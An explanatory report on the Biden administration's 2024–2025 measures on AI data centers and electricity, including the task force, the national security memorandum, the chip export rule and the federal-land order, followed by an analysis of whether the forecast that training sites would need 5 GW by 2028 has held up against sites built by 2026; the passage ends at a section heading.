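# The Biden administration's last orders on AI data centers and electricity, and what they show about expected AI timelines

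## What the White House did on AI and electricity from September 2024 to January 2025

In the last months of Joe Biden's presidency, the White House tried to get very large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) built in the United States, along with the power plants to run them. On September 12, 2024, officials met the heads of the leading AI companies and several power companies, and set up a task force. On October 24, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (the October 2024 memorandum), the country's first national security strategy for AI. On January 13, 2025, the administration issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips. On January 14, six days before Donald Trump took office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 (the January 2025 order), which offered federal land to companies willing to build AI data centers and new power plants at their own expense.

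Electricity was an unusual subject for some of the people working on it. Benjamin Della Rocca, who led the drafting of the January 2025 order, was a technology director at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and military affairs. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview he gave after leaving government, he said he had never pictured himself reading environmental permitting law and watching law school lectures on the Clean Air Act at the NSC. He took up the subject because of how companies make AI models.

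### Why AI needs power plants

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so officials cared about the security of data centers as well as their number. "Compute" means both the amount of calculation that goes into training or using a model and the chips that supply it. Using a finished model also takes compute, but smaller data centers around the country can share that work. Della Rocca treated the single enormous site for training as a separate problem, the one he wanted the January 2025 order to solve.

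*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the official text of the order in the Federal Register, defines a frontier model as one that roughly matches or surpasses the best in existence when its developer makes it, either in performance or in the compute used to make it. A frontier AI data center is one where a developer could produce such a model within a reasonable time. Because the standard depends on the best models at the time, a data center that met it in 2025 might not meet it in 2028.

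Power for sites of this size is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. All the power plants in the United States together can generate roughly 1,300 GW. Supplying a gigawatt to one site takes more than building a power plant, because a new plant or a large new customer also needs interconnection, a physical link to the electric grid that the grid's operator has approved.

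All this compute might eventually produce powerful AI, which here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Many people call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, dislikes that term, but in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) he defined it in the standard way, as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. A person's timeline is their estimate of when such a system will arrive.

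### The roundtable, the memorandum and the grid meeting

The Department of Energy had been working on data centers since the summer. The law firm Gibson Dunn recounted in *Biden Administration AI Data Center Push* (2024) that a working group under the department's advisory board had urged it to explore spreading out AI data centers so that their electricity demand would not be concentrated in a few places. The department had also listed the tax credits, loans and technical help available to data center developers. The Department of Commerce was collecting public comments on how the government should support the industry's growth.

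On September 12, 2024, the White House hosted a roundtable on AI and electricity and listed twelve participants from industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran companies that train frontier models. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sent senior executives, and Jensen Huang came from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. CoreWeave and Quality Technology Services, which build or operate data centers, were also represented. The other three participants were the heads of the electricity companies AES and Exelon and of the Electric Power Research Institute.

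Eighteen government officials attended, and their jobs give some idea of how many purposes the meeting had to serve. Three came from the NSC: Tarun Chhabra, Della Rocca and Jake Sullivan, who led it as national security adviser. The National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy for the president, had four, including its head, Lael Brainard. John Podesta and Ali Zaidi were there for climate policy. The secretaries of energy and commerce came with their staff. The companies that run the largest cloud data centers reaffirmed at the meeting their pledges to reach net zero carbon emissions.

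The main result was the Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure, led by the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the office of the White House deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Its members were to coordinate policy across agencies, get each agency to name a single contact for developers, and make sure data center projects got the staff and priority they needed. They were also to work out which powers the government already had to support these projects and which new ones it would need from Congress. The January 2025 order reads like an answer to that question, since it relied on land that two departments already controlled.

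The other announcements were modest, and most involved coordination or advice. The Permitting Council, a federal body that speeds up reviews of large projects, would set timetables with developers. The Army Corps of Engineers would identify existing nationwide permits that data center builders could use. The Department of Energy would create a team to work with the industry and keep sharing advice on reusing closed coal plant sites, which already have grid connections. A White House with only a mild interest in AI could have announced nearly all of these measures.

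The October 2024 memorandum was more substantial, at nearly 40 pages according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It dealt mainly with how defense and intelligence agencies should use AI and protect it from foreign spies, but Biden also told his staff to speed up permits for AI data centers and their power supply. According to the White House's summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum's basic premise was that advances at the frontier of AI would matter for national security and foreign policy "in the near future."

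The officials did not specify there how near this was. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) cautioned that nobody can predict technological change with certainty. He then attributed recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment by industry and larger sets of training data. He wrote that these trends showed "little sign of abating," and that AI of the current kind "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose." This is a hedged forecast that the trend will continue, and it gives no date. That autumn, Sullivan warned more bluntly that a shortage of electricity could stop the trend in the United States.

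Five days later, on October 29, the task force met with grid operators, power companies and software firms to discuss whether better software, including AI, could shorten the wait to connect new power plants to the grid. Before a plant can connect, the grid's operator has to study how it would affect the network and which upgrades it would require. By the White House's count, nearly 2,600 GW of proposed power plants and batteries, twice the country's generating capacity, were in the interconnection queue, waiting for approval. The Department of Energy announced an upcoming program that would use AI to help developers file applications that operators could evaluate faster.

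The same queue also delayed solar farms unrelated to AI, and officials discussed that problem too. They hoped to bring clean power online sooner for factories and electric vehicles as well as data centers. Someone who knew only about this meeting would think its subject was energy policy, with AI as one part.

### The last week: chips and land

Trump won the election a week after that meeting, and the Biden administration's two most ambitious acts came at the end of its term. The export rule of January 13, 2025, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, limited how many advanced AI chips companies could ship to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the terms. Sales to 18 close allies and partners stayed unrestricted. Elsewhere, except in "countries of concern," orders of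 up to about 1,700 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, needed no license. Larger orders from buyers without special status counted toward a cap of 50,000 GPUs per country, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and security.

Companies that met security standards could get more GPUs. A company approved for a single country could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 GPUs there over two years. A company with headquarters in the United States or a close ally could qualify for a broader approval and place up to 7 percent of its global AI computing capacity in countries around the world. The rule also restricted transfers of advanced models' weights to buyers the government did not trust, but only if the developers kept those weights private.

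Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, drew about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly double that with its share of servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, the 50,000 chips allowed under the ordinary cap would need about 70 megawatts, and even 320,000 would need a little under half a gigawatt. A country under the ordinary cap could therefore have had plenty of AI services, but nothing close to the gigawatt-scale training sites that officials were planning for in the United States. This seems to have been deliberate, since officials described the 7 percent limit as a way for trusted companies to expand abroad "while keeping frontier training at home."

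That aim connects the export rule to a policy about power plants. A developer that cannot get a gigawatt of power in Virginia may look for it in the Persian Gulf. The rule made that harder, although it left the 18 allies open, and restricting sites abroad gave the government more reason to make room for data centers at home. Officials used nearly the same words for both measures. The January 13 fact sheet on the export rule called it essential not to "offshore this critical technology," and the White House fact sheet on the land order the next day described AI as "too important to be offshored." Chhabra told reporters it was "really vital" that the industry could build what it needed to train and use powerful models in the United States, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The law firm Clifford Chance also discussed the two measures together in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*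 (2025).

In the January 2025 order, Biden told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites, if possible, where companies could lease land for frontier AI data centers, aiming to have them running by the end of 2027. Among other conditions, the companies would have to pay all the costs and match their full electricity needs with new clean power, meaning power from sources that emit little or no carbon dioxide. Parvini (2025) noted in *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*, an Associated Press report from the day of the signing, that with less than a week left in Biden's term, nobody knew whether Trump would keep the order.

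Trump kept neither measure. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the export rule, but on May 13 the Department of Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It did so because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Kirkland & Ellis's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explained that a formal notice and a replacement rule were to follow. In July, Trump revoked the January 2025 order with an order of his own, whose text is in Ballotpedia's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

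### The officials

Sullivan was the most senior of the four people who recur in this account, and the backing for an aggressive AI policy came largely from him. Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025, with China as the main concern, and led the council's work on export controls, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Buchanan advised the White House on AI. Della Rocca has said that he led the White House's work on AI infrastructure.

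Their interest in compute predated the task force by years. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan described a small group, including himself and Chhabra, that arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He credited this conviction to the "scaling laws," research published in 2020 by Amodei and others that measured how models improve with more compute. Sullivan listened to the group when few people in government cared about the subject, and in 2022 they got their first limits on chip sales to China. On this account, the data center policy was a late step in a long effort, in which the same people first tried to limit China's supply of compute and later turned to possible constraints on America's.

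What these officials wrote and said in office is better evidence of what they believed then than what they have said since leaving government. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to his biography in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026). When Buchanan appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025, Klein stressed that his guest was not working for an AI lab. By the end of that year, Buchanan was disclosing that he did some advising for Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic trains frontier models and has an obvious interest in how people see the future of AI. That doesn't make the officials' recollections false, but it is a reason to treat them with some care.

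Six weeks after leaving office, Buchanan told Klein that he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency." In a posted excerpt from the same conversation, titled *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he described the administration as laying a foundation for something that would arrive only after it ended. This is direct testimony that these acts rested on a belief that powerful AI was near, but it comes from one adviser, after the fact.

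Buchanan also gave a good reason for doubt. He said in his later interview that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies," because advanced chips matter for nuclear weapons and codebreaking anyway. Much the same could be true of the data centers. A president who saw AI as just another big industry would still want it built at home, and one who cared mostly about the climate might be glad to have rich companies paying for new geothermal and nuclear plants. We can tell these motives apart only where they would lead to different policies. A deadline much tighter than ordinary industrial policy would need is evidence that officials expected something soon. If they insisted on a condition even though it slowed construction, that is evidence they had other aims too.

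## How expected AI progress was turned into gigawatts, and how the forecast has held up

On the day Biden signed the January 2025 order, Chhabra gave reporters an unusually specific forecast. Parvini quoted him as saying that by around 2028, leading developers would be seeking to run data centers with "as much as five gigawatts of capacity for training AI models." All of Microsoft's data centers together had about 5 GW at the start of 2024, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest site by power capacity used to train a released model by mid-2025, in Memphis and owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 0.15 GW.

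Chhabra's "as much as" makes 5 GW an upper figure, and "seeking" makes this a forecast of what companies would want, which could come true even if nobody managed to build it. He was talking only about training, not the everyday use of AI. Much of the order still depends on this number. The usual permits and grid connections would take far too long if developers were going to want several gigawatts in one place within three years. If they were going to want half a gigawatt, the government had much less reason to look for military land.

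### Where the five gigawatts came from

Chhabra did not explain the number in the remarks that reporters quoted, but people in the industry had been using it for most of a year. In March 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a 5 GW project called Stargate. In June, John Ketchum, the head of NextEra Energy, a large producer of clean power, said some tech companies, which he didn't name, had asked NextEra to find sites that could support 5 GW. "That's the size of powering the city of Miami," he said, according to *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout*, a Bloomberg report in The Irish Times.

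In September, shortly after the roundtable that Altman attended, OpenAI gave White House officials a document about the economic benefits of building 5 GW data centers, later published as *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024). The company wrote that it had estimated the size from "computational demand trends for frontier AI models," but didn't show the calculation. Each campus would have 2 million GPUs and 30 million square feet of floor space, cost $100 billion, and bring in $40 billion of revenue a year. OpenAI calculated the annual benefits in 2028 dollars to allow time for construction, so its date was also close to Chhabra's.

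Most of the document is tables of jobs and economic growth for twelve states, including all seven that both parties expected to decide the November election. It was a lobbying document. An OpenAI source told DatacenterDynamics that 5 GW was "illustrative of the level of scale" the company thought necessary, not definitive.

The technical numbers are consistent with each other. Five gigawatts for 2 million GPUs is 2.5 kilowatts each, much more than an H100 needs. But Nvidia's next chip, the B200, draws 1 kilowatt by itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies standard multipliers of 1.74 for the rest of the server and the networking, and a further 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overhead. These bring a B200 to between 2.1 and 2.4 kilowatts, so OpenAI was probably thinking of chips of that generation. OpenAI's price looks low, though. By 2026, Epoch AI was estimating a typical cost of $30 billion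 per gigawatt of total capacity, or $150 billion for a five-gigawatt site.

The White House had an OpenAI paper with the same size and nearly the same date four months before Chhabra spoke, but it's only an inference that he got the number there. He may have heard it from several companies, since NextEra's customers were asking for the same thing, and his phrase about what "leading AI developers" would seek sounds like a summary of what developers had told the government. His staff could also have calculated it themselves.

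This affects how much we can infer from the forecast about what officials themselves expected. A company that wants cheap land and fast permits has a reason to give a high estimate, and an official who repeats it may only be relaying the company's request. OpenAI, for example, wrote to the Department of Commerce that autumn that AI might require 100 GW of new power by 2030.

The 5 GW figure kept appearing after the order. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* projected that the company would use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It expected frontier training by a handful of competing American companies to need 20 to 25 GW in total by 2028. Anthropic said that leading developers and other experts expected 5 GW by 2028 to 2030, and that its own projections agreed.

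The footnotes to that sentence cite two sources from October 2024, a law firm's account of what leading AI companies expected and a report by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP argued that staying at the forefront would likely require being able to build "five gigawatt clusters within five years," or by about 2029. In October 2025, *AI Requires Massive Allocations of Energy*, from the think tank CNAS, repeated that "one leading AI company" expected to need 5 GW in 2028.

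Anthropic's projection came too late to be Chhabra's source, and it isn't clear how far it counts as independent support. Chhabra went to work for Anthropic after he left government. The company has its own plans and internal research on how its models improve with compute, which outsiders lack. But several of the later mentions of 5 GW seem to trace back to the same few companies.

### How to get from compute to power

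Della Rocca, the order's main drafter, explained his reasoning to ChinaTalk. He said the compute required by frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 every year, "based on publicly available statistics." Even after allowing for more efficient chips and "other countervailing factors," he said, a frontier training run would need gigawatts within a few years. His growth rate matches Epoch AI's well-known estimate, which is probably its source.

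The calculation is simple enough to redo. A training run takes a certain number of arithmetic operations. Dividing that number by how many operations the hardware can do per unit of energy gives the energy for the whole run. Dividing the energy by the length of the run gives the power. For yearly growth, this becomes:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

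xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at the Memphis site, using about 4 × 10^26 operations. If each chip does around 400 trillion useful operations a second, 40 percent of its peak in a common format, the run takes about 116 days. If xAI wants 4.5 times as much compute a year later, with chips 1.4 times as energy-efficient and a run 1.4 times as long, it needs 2.3 times the power, so the site grows from 0.15 GW to about 0.34 GW.

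EPRI gives measured values for all three inputs. Compute for the ten largest models at any given time has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018. The most widely used AI chips have become 40 percent more efficient each year, while a broader set of chips has improved by 26 percent. Training runs have become 26 percent longer each year for notable models overall, and about 50 percent longer for frontier models.

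The estimate for 2028 is 2.8 GW, starting from 0.1 GW in 2024 and using Della Rocca's midpoint of 4.5 for annual growth and 1.4 for both of the other inputs. The table shows how changing one input affects the result.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth | Run length growth | Power of the largest run in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 GW |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 GW |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 GW |
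| 4.5 | 1.26 | 1.4 | 4.2 GW |
| 4.5 | 1.52 | 1.4 | 2.0 GW |
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 GW |
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.1 GW |
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 7.3 GW |
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 1 (no change) | 10.7 GW |

The power forecast depends most on the assumed length of training runs, although people rarely mention it. Assuming that runs stay the same length, instead of getting 50 percent longer each year, multiplies the forecast by 5. Raising the assumed growth in compute from 4x to 5x a year multiplies it by about 2.4.

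Growth in run length of 1.4 times a year is also hard to believe, because a run that took 100 days in 2024 would take 384 days in 2028. A developer would wait more than a year for a model designed with last year's ideas, while competitors tried out new ones. EPRI and Epoch AI therefore expected run length to grow more slowly, by 10 to 20 percent a year. With 20 percent growth, the formula gives 5.1 GW, almost exactly Chhabra's figure. So an official could have reached 5 GW from published trends, without assuming anything special about AI or relying on OpenAI's claims.

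EPRI points out that the inputs affect one another. A company that can't make its runs longer may build a bigger site to compensate, as the formula assumes, or it may accept slower growth in compute. Better chips could also lead companies to train larger models instead of saving power. One way to avoid this problem is to extrapolate directly from the power used by past training runs. That power grew by a factor of 2.2 a year between 2018 and 2025, which would take 0.1 GW in 2024 to about 2.3 GW in 2028.

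The forecast also depends on which year the 0.1 GW starting point is assigned to. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts (0.022 GW), and EPRI put the largest training runs of mid-2025 at 0.1 to 0.15 GW. If 0.1 GW describes 2025 better than 2024, the formula should include one less year of growth, which more than halves the figure in the first row, from 2.8 GW to 1.2 GW.

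### What other forecasters expected

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether limits on power, chips or training data would stop training compute from growing fourfold every year until 2030, and concluded that the growth could continue. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would need more than 5 GW, according to Epoch AI's later summary. The study was the most detailed public analysis available to officials in the autumn of 2024, and its date for reaching the size Chhabra had given was two years later than his.

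The research organization RAND had a lower forecast for 2028 but expected rapid growth afterward. In January 2025 it estimated that, if compute kept growing at its current rate, the largest training site might need as much as 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030, as reported in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. That is growth of about 2.8 times a year, which would take the largest site past 5 GW around the middle of 2029. RAND also extrapolated from chip supply to estimate that AI as a whole would need 68 GW worldwide by 2027.

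Later in 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI published the forecast that uses the formula. They assumed that compute would grow 4.2 times a year, efficiency 33 to 52 percent a year and run length 10 to 20 percent a year. The high estimate for efficiency allowed for training with numbers that have fewer digits, which lets a chip do more with the same energy. Under these assumptions, power grows 2.3 to 2.9 times a year, a little faster than the historical 2.2. The two concluded that the largest runs would take 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and more than 4 GW in 2030. Epoch AI gave a full range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. In separate research on AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the power needed by the largest had doubled every year. At that rate, the largest would need a bit over 2 GW in 2028 and 9 GW in 2030.

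All of these put a 5 GW run or site in 2029 or 2030, and their figures for 2028 are between 1 and a little over 2 GW. Chhabra's forecast was therefore at the high end, about one or two years earlier than the others. It was still plausible, because going from 0.1 GW in 2024 to 5 GW in 2028 requires power to grow by about 2.7 times a year, which is within EPRI's range. There is also good reason to plan for the high end when deciding how much land and transmission to prepare, since a site found to be too small in 2028 couldn't be expanded in time.

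The agreement among these forecasts is also less reassuring because Epoch AI collected much of their data and because they all extrapolate a trend that was only about six years old in its current form.

### Reasons the trend might not have led to giant sites

Della Rocca argued that gigawatt sites would be necessary "assuming the current paradigm of AI training continues." There were at least three ways that paradigm might change.

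Developers could spread a training run over several sites. Companies pack the chips in a run together because they have to keep exchanging results, but this constraint has loosened. EPRI reported that developers had synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus that each include more than one campus. Which company has the largest AI site depends partly on whether each cluster counts as one site. Spreading out a run doesn't reduce the total power it needs, but finding 1 GW in each of five places is far easier than finding 5 GW in one, and a president doesn't need to offer federal land for it. Of the three possibilities, this one weakens the case for the order the most.

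Companies could also use more of their compute to run models than to train them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became prominent in late 2024 and use much more compute per answer. According to Epoch AI, power for AI was split roughly equally among training, experiments and running finished models by 2025. Anthropic acknowledged that many people expected running models to take as much as training or more.

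Training can still grow, however. Developers have to train reasoning models too, and those improve with more training. A better model also saves compute every time someone uses it, so heavier use makes a large training run more worthwhile. In a simplified analysis of this trade-off, Epoch AI's researchers found that a company should spend about equally on training models and running them.

Developers could also find ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two thirds every year, according to research cited by EPRI. In late 2024 and early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with models trained on about a tenth of the compute of similar American ones. Training one of them took around 3 megawatts of power.

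The formula leaves out gains in algorithmic efficiency because the growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year measures the compute developers actually used while their algorithms were improving. They used the efficiency gains to build better models rather than to reduce their power bills. The reaction to DeepSeek, which came in the same month as the January 2025 order, was a fair test of whether efficiency reduces the demand for compute. Every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment for 2025 rather than cutting back.

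Money seems a more serious limit. The cost of training frontier models has multiplied by about 2.4 each year, and at that rate a single training cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. EPRI and Epoch AI wrote that growth this fast must eventually slow, almost certainly by the 2030s. A slowdown that late would leave a forecast for 2028 mostly intact.

### The objection that nobody could build it

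Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear plant operator Constellation Energy, heard in 2024 that Altman was talking about building five to seven sites of 5 GW each. "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer," he told Bloomberg, in the report that The Irish Times carried. He added that it certainly couldn't be done in time to matter for national security. OpenAI's document gave no number of sites, and someone familiar with its plans said it meant to start with one. But Dominguez doubted that anyone could supply even one 5 GW site soon enough.

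His company had no obvious reason to understate demand. A week earlier, it had agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft for twenty years. But power from existing plants is worth more if new plants are slow to be built. U.S. nuclear plants had a combined capacity of 96 GW, so one of Altman's sites would use the equivalent of 5 percent of it.

Others in the field broadly agreed with him that it would be difficult. Ketchum said that some places in the country could fit 1 GW, but that finding one for 5 GW would take work, and that supplying it would require new wind and solar farms, batteries and a grid connection. Della Rocca told ChinaTalk it was unrealistic, at least in the short term, to expect sites with "three to five gigawatts" of power plants right next to the data center. He therefore cared a lot about power lines, and hoped the Department of Energy could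 help build short ones, dozens of miles long, much faster than the average of ten years for a new line.

RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* looked for suitable sites, and the most feasible single one it found was the Rockport power plant in Indiana. It estimated that Rockport could offer 4.2 GW of dependable capacity by 2030, which is a little less than Chhabra's figure and two years after his date.

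Anthropic thought it could be done, but its timetable left little room for delay. It expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so a site due to operate in 2028 needed its permits and most other approvals by 2026. Approval to connect a new power plant to the grid typically took four to six years, and manufacturers needed about three years to deliver some of the equipment.

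Dominguez and Chhabra could both be right, since Dominguez was talking about what companies could build and Chhabra about what they would want. In that case, demand would exceed supply in 2028, which is the kind of gap the order was meant to close.

### What companies had built by late 2026

The best public record is Epoch AI's database, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers count the cooling units on a building and estimate how much heat they can remove or, when they have the figures, multiply the number of chips by the power each one uses. Both methods estimate IT power, the capacity available for computing equipment. The total for the site, including cooling, is usually 20 to 40 percent higher. The estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

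The table's figures for sites in operation are Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. The plans come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A dash means a site was not among the five largest by that measure.

| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power in operation | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
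| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | – |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | – | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | – | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | – | 1,632 MW (2028) |

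SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI. Including cooling and other overhead, Colossus 2 probably has a capacity of about 1.7 GW, more than ten times that of the Memphis site that trained Grok 3. None of these eight sites is on land that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy offered for lease. The companies found their own locations, and some found their own power. At the first Memphis site, xAI used gas generators while it waited for a larger grid connection, and satellite images show gas turbines next to the data center in Abilene. The largest sites went from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

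Sites have grown faster than the cautious forecasts implied. RAND expected training to demand up to 1 GW in one location by 2028, and two sites passed that size in 2026. But a site's capacity isn't the same as the power of one training run, because companies divide sites among several users and purposes, as the table shows. Outsiders often don't know how much power each user takes.

The formula has done well so far, and we can also check its inputs against the record. Since mid-2024, the power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year, as the first row of the earlier table assumes. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Dividing the second growth rate by the first shows that computing per unit of power has improved around 1.4 times a year, the same rate the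 formula used.

If that pace continued, Chhabra would be about right. Two more doublings, at ten months each, would bring 1,246 MW to about 5 GW by the summer of 2028.

The sites under construction suggest a smaller figure. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI expected in mid-2026 that no data center would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site in Epoch AI's database, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total. OpenAI has announced a larger site in southeastern Georgia, which should come online in 2028 with 3.2 GW. There may be others, because the database includes planned sites only once construction has started and covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. But a company that wanted 5 GW running in one place by the end of 2028 would have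 to be well into construction soon, and no such project is visible.

A single site will therefore probably reach around 3 GW in 2028, but is unlikely to reach 5 GW. If the ten-month doubling time holds after that, the first 5 GW site would open in 2029. Dominguez was probably right that nobody could build one by Chhabra's date, although the industry has come closer than his remarks suggested.

The demand that Chhabra predicted did appear, and companies have met it by spreading out their data centers. OpenAI, which had asked for 5 GW on one campus, says it first aimed for 10 GW across many sites and is now planning beyond that. Anthropic uses data centers in several states. Its forecasts have become vaguer about dates. In 2025 it wrote that the country's AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that one of its own training runs would take 5 GW in 2028. By February 2026 it was writing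 that a single model would "soon require gigawatts of power" and that the industry would need the 50 GW "over the next several years."

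## The warning that a power shortage could cost the United States its lead

Sullivan gave the warning in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on October 24, 2024, the day Biden signed the October 2024 memorandum. Sullivan said the country had to build quickly over the next few years, "adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power ..." or "we will risk falling behind." He introduced this as the one thing that was certain, though he spoke at length elsewhere in the speech about how uncertain AI's future was.

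His few sentences on electricity came in a list of what the United States needed to stay ahead, after skilled immigrants and chips and before research funding. He didn't explain his range or say whom the country would fall behind, although elsewhere in the speech the main rival was China. He seemed more worried that the military would adopt AI too slowly. He said America could have the best models and still lose because it failed to use them.

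Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm had said a month earlier that the country would add 60 GW of clean power that year, according to Axios' *Energy secretary says U.S. can meet increasing demand* (2024). At that rate, it would add the low end of the range, "tens" of gigawatts, within a year and the high end, 200 GW, in less than four. But much of the new capacity was solar, and solar panels produce only about a quarter of their full capacity on average, while a data center runs day and night. Supplying the 50 GW that Anthropic later expected American AI to need by 2028 would take around 200 GW of solar panels, plus batteries.

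Other customers needed power too. David Turk, who had been Granholm's deputy, told Congress that grid planners' five-year forecasts of demand growth had risen from 23 GW to 128 GW in two years (Turk 2025, *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*). So "hundreds of gigawatts" was a reasonable figure for everything the grid would need, but a high one for AI alone.

### The memorandum and the rest of the administration

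In the memorandum, Biden made the point more mildly. He wrote that to keep its lead, the United States had to go on developing the world's best AI chips and building the most advanced data centers for them. He told the office of the White House chief of staff to work with the Department of Energy to speed up permits, approvals and incentives for data centers and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and fiber cables serving them. He set no deadline for this task, though many of the tasks around it in the memorandum had deadlines of 90 or 180 days.

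Two other provisions were relevant to power. The Department of Energy had 180 days to start a pilot project on "federated" AI, which uses computers or data in separate places and might reduce the need for giant sites. The National Economic Council also had 180 days to assess the strengths of American AI companies and the risks to them, and Biden suggested it look at their electricity needs.

The White House published the part on electricity, *AI Assessment* (2025), on January 14, 2025, the day of the land order. It covers a much longer period than Sullivan's speech. *AI Assessment* warns that without solutions on power and permits, the country would have trouble keeping its lead "over the coming decades." It cites estimates that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. It gives no sign that others in the White House expected powerful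 AI within a few years.

Biden was blunter that day. "We will not let America be out-built," he said in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025). Vice President Kamala Harris said in a White House statement that the country needed large data centers and clean power to keep its competitive advantage.

Granholm was more relaxed. She expected AI alone to raise energy demand by 15 percent in the next few years, but told the Axios event that "we can do this." Ten days later she warned that nobody would want data centers built in the country if ordinary citizens had to pay for the extra power, as Dabbs (2024) reported in *Granholm*.

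John Podesta, Biden's adviser on international climate policy, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, mostly appear in joint statements. After the September roundtable, the White House (2024) listed both among the officials who committed to keeping America's lead, and called developing leading AI at home "vital for protecting national security." At the October meeting on grid software, Podesta joined Granholm and others in urging companies to meet demand while keeping costs low and hitting climate targets, according to the White House (2024).

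The warning that a lack of electricity could cost the country its lead came mainly from Sullivan. Raimondo said in January that the risks to national security become "even more intense" as AI becomes more powerful, but Industrial Info's *Biden Issues Order Supporting Gigawatt-Scale Data Centers on Federal Lands* shows that she was talking about the chip export rule.

### A dissent over 180 megawatts

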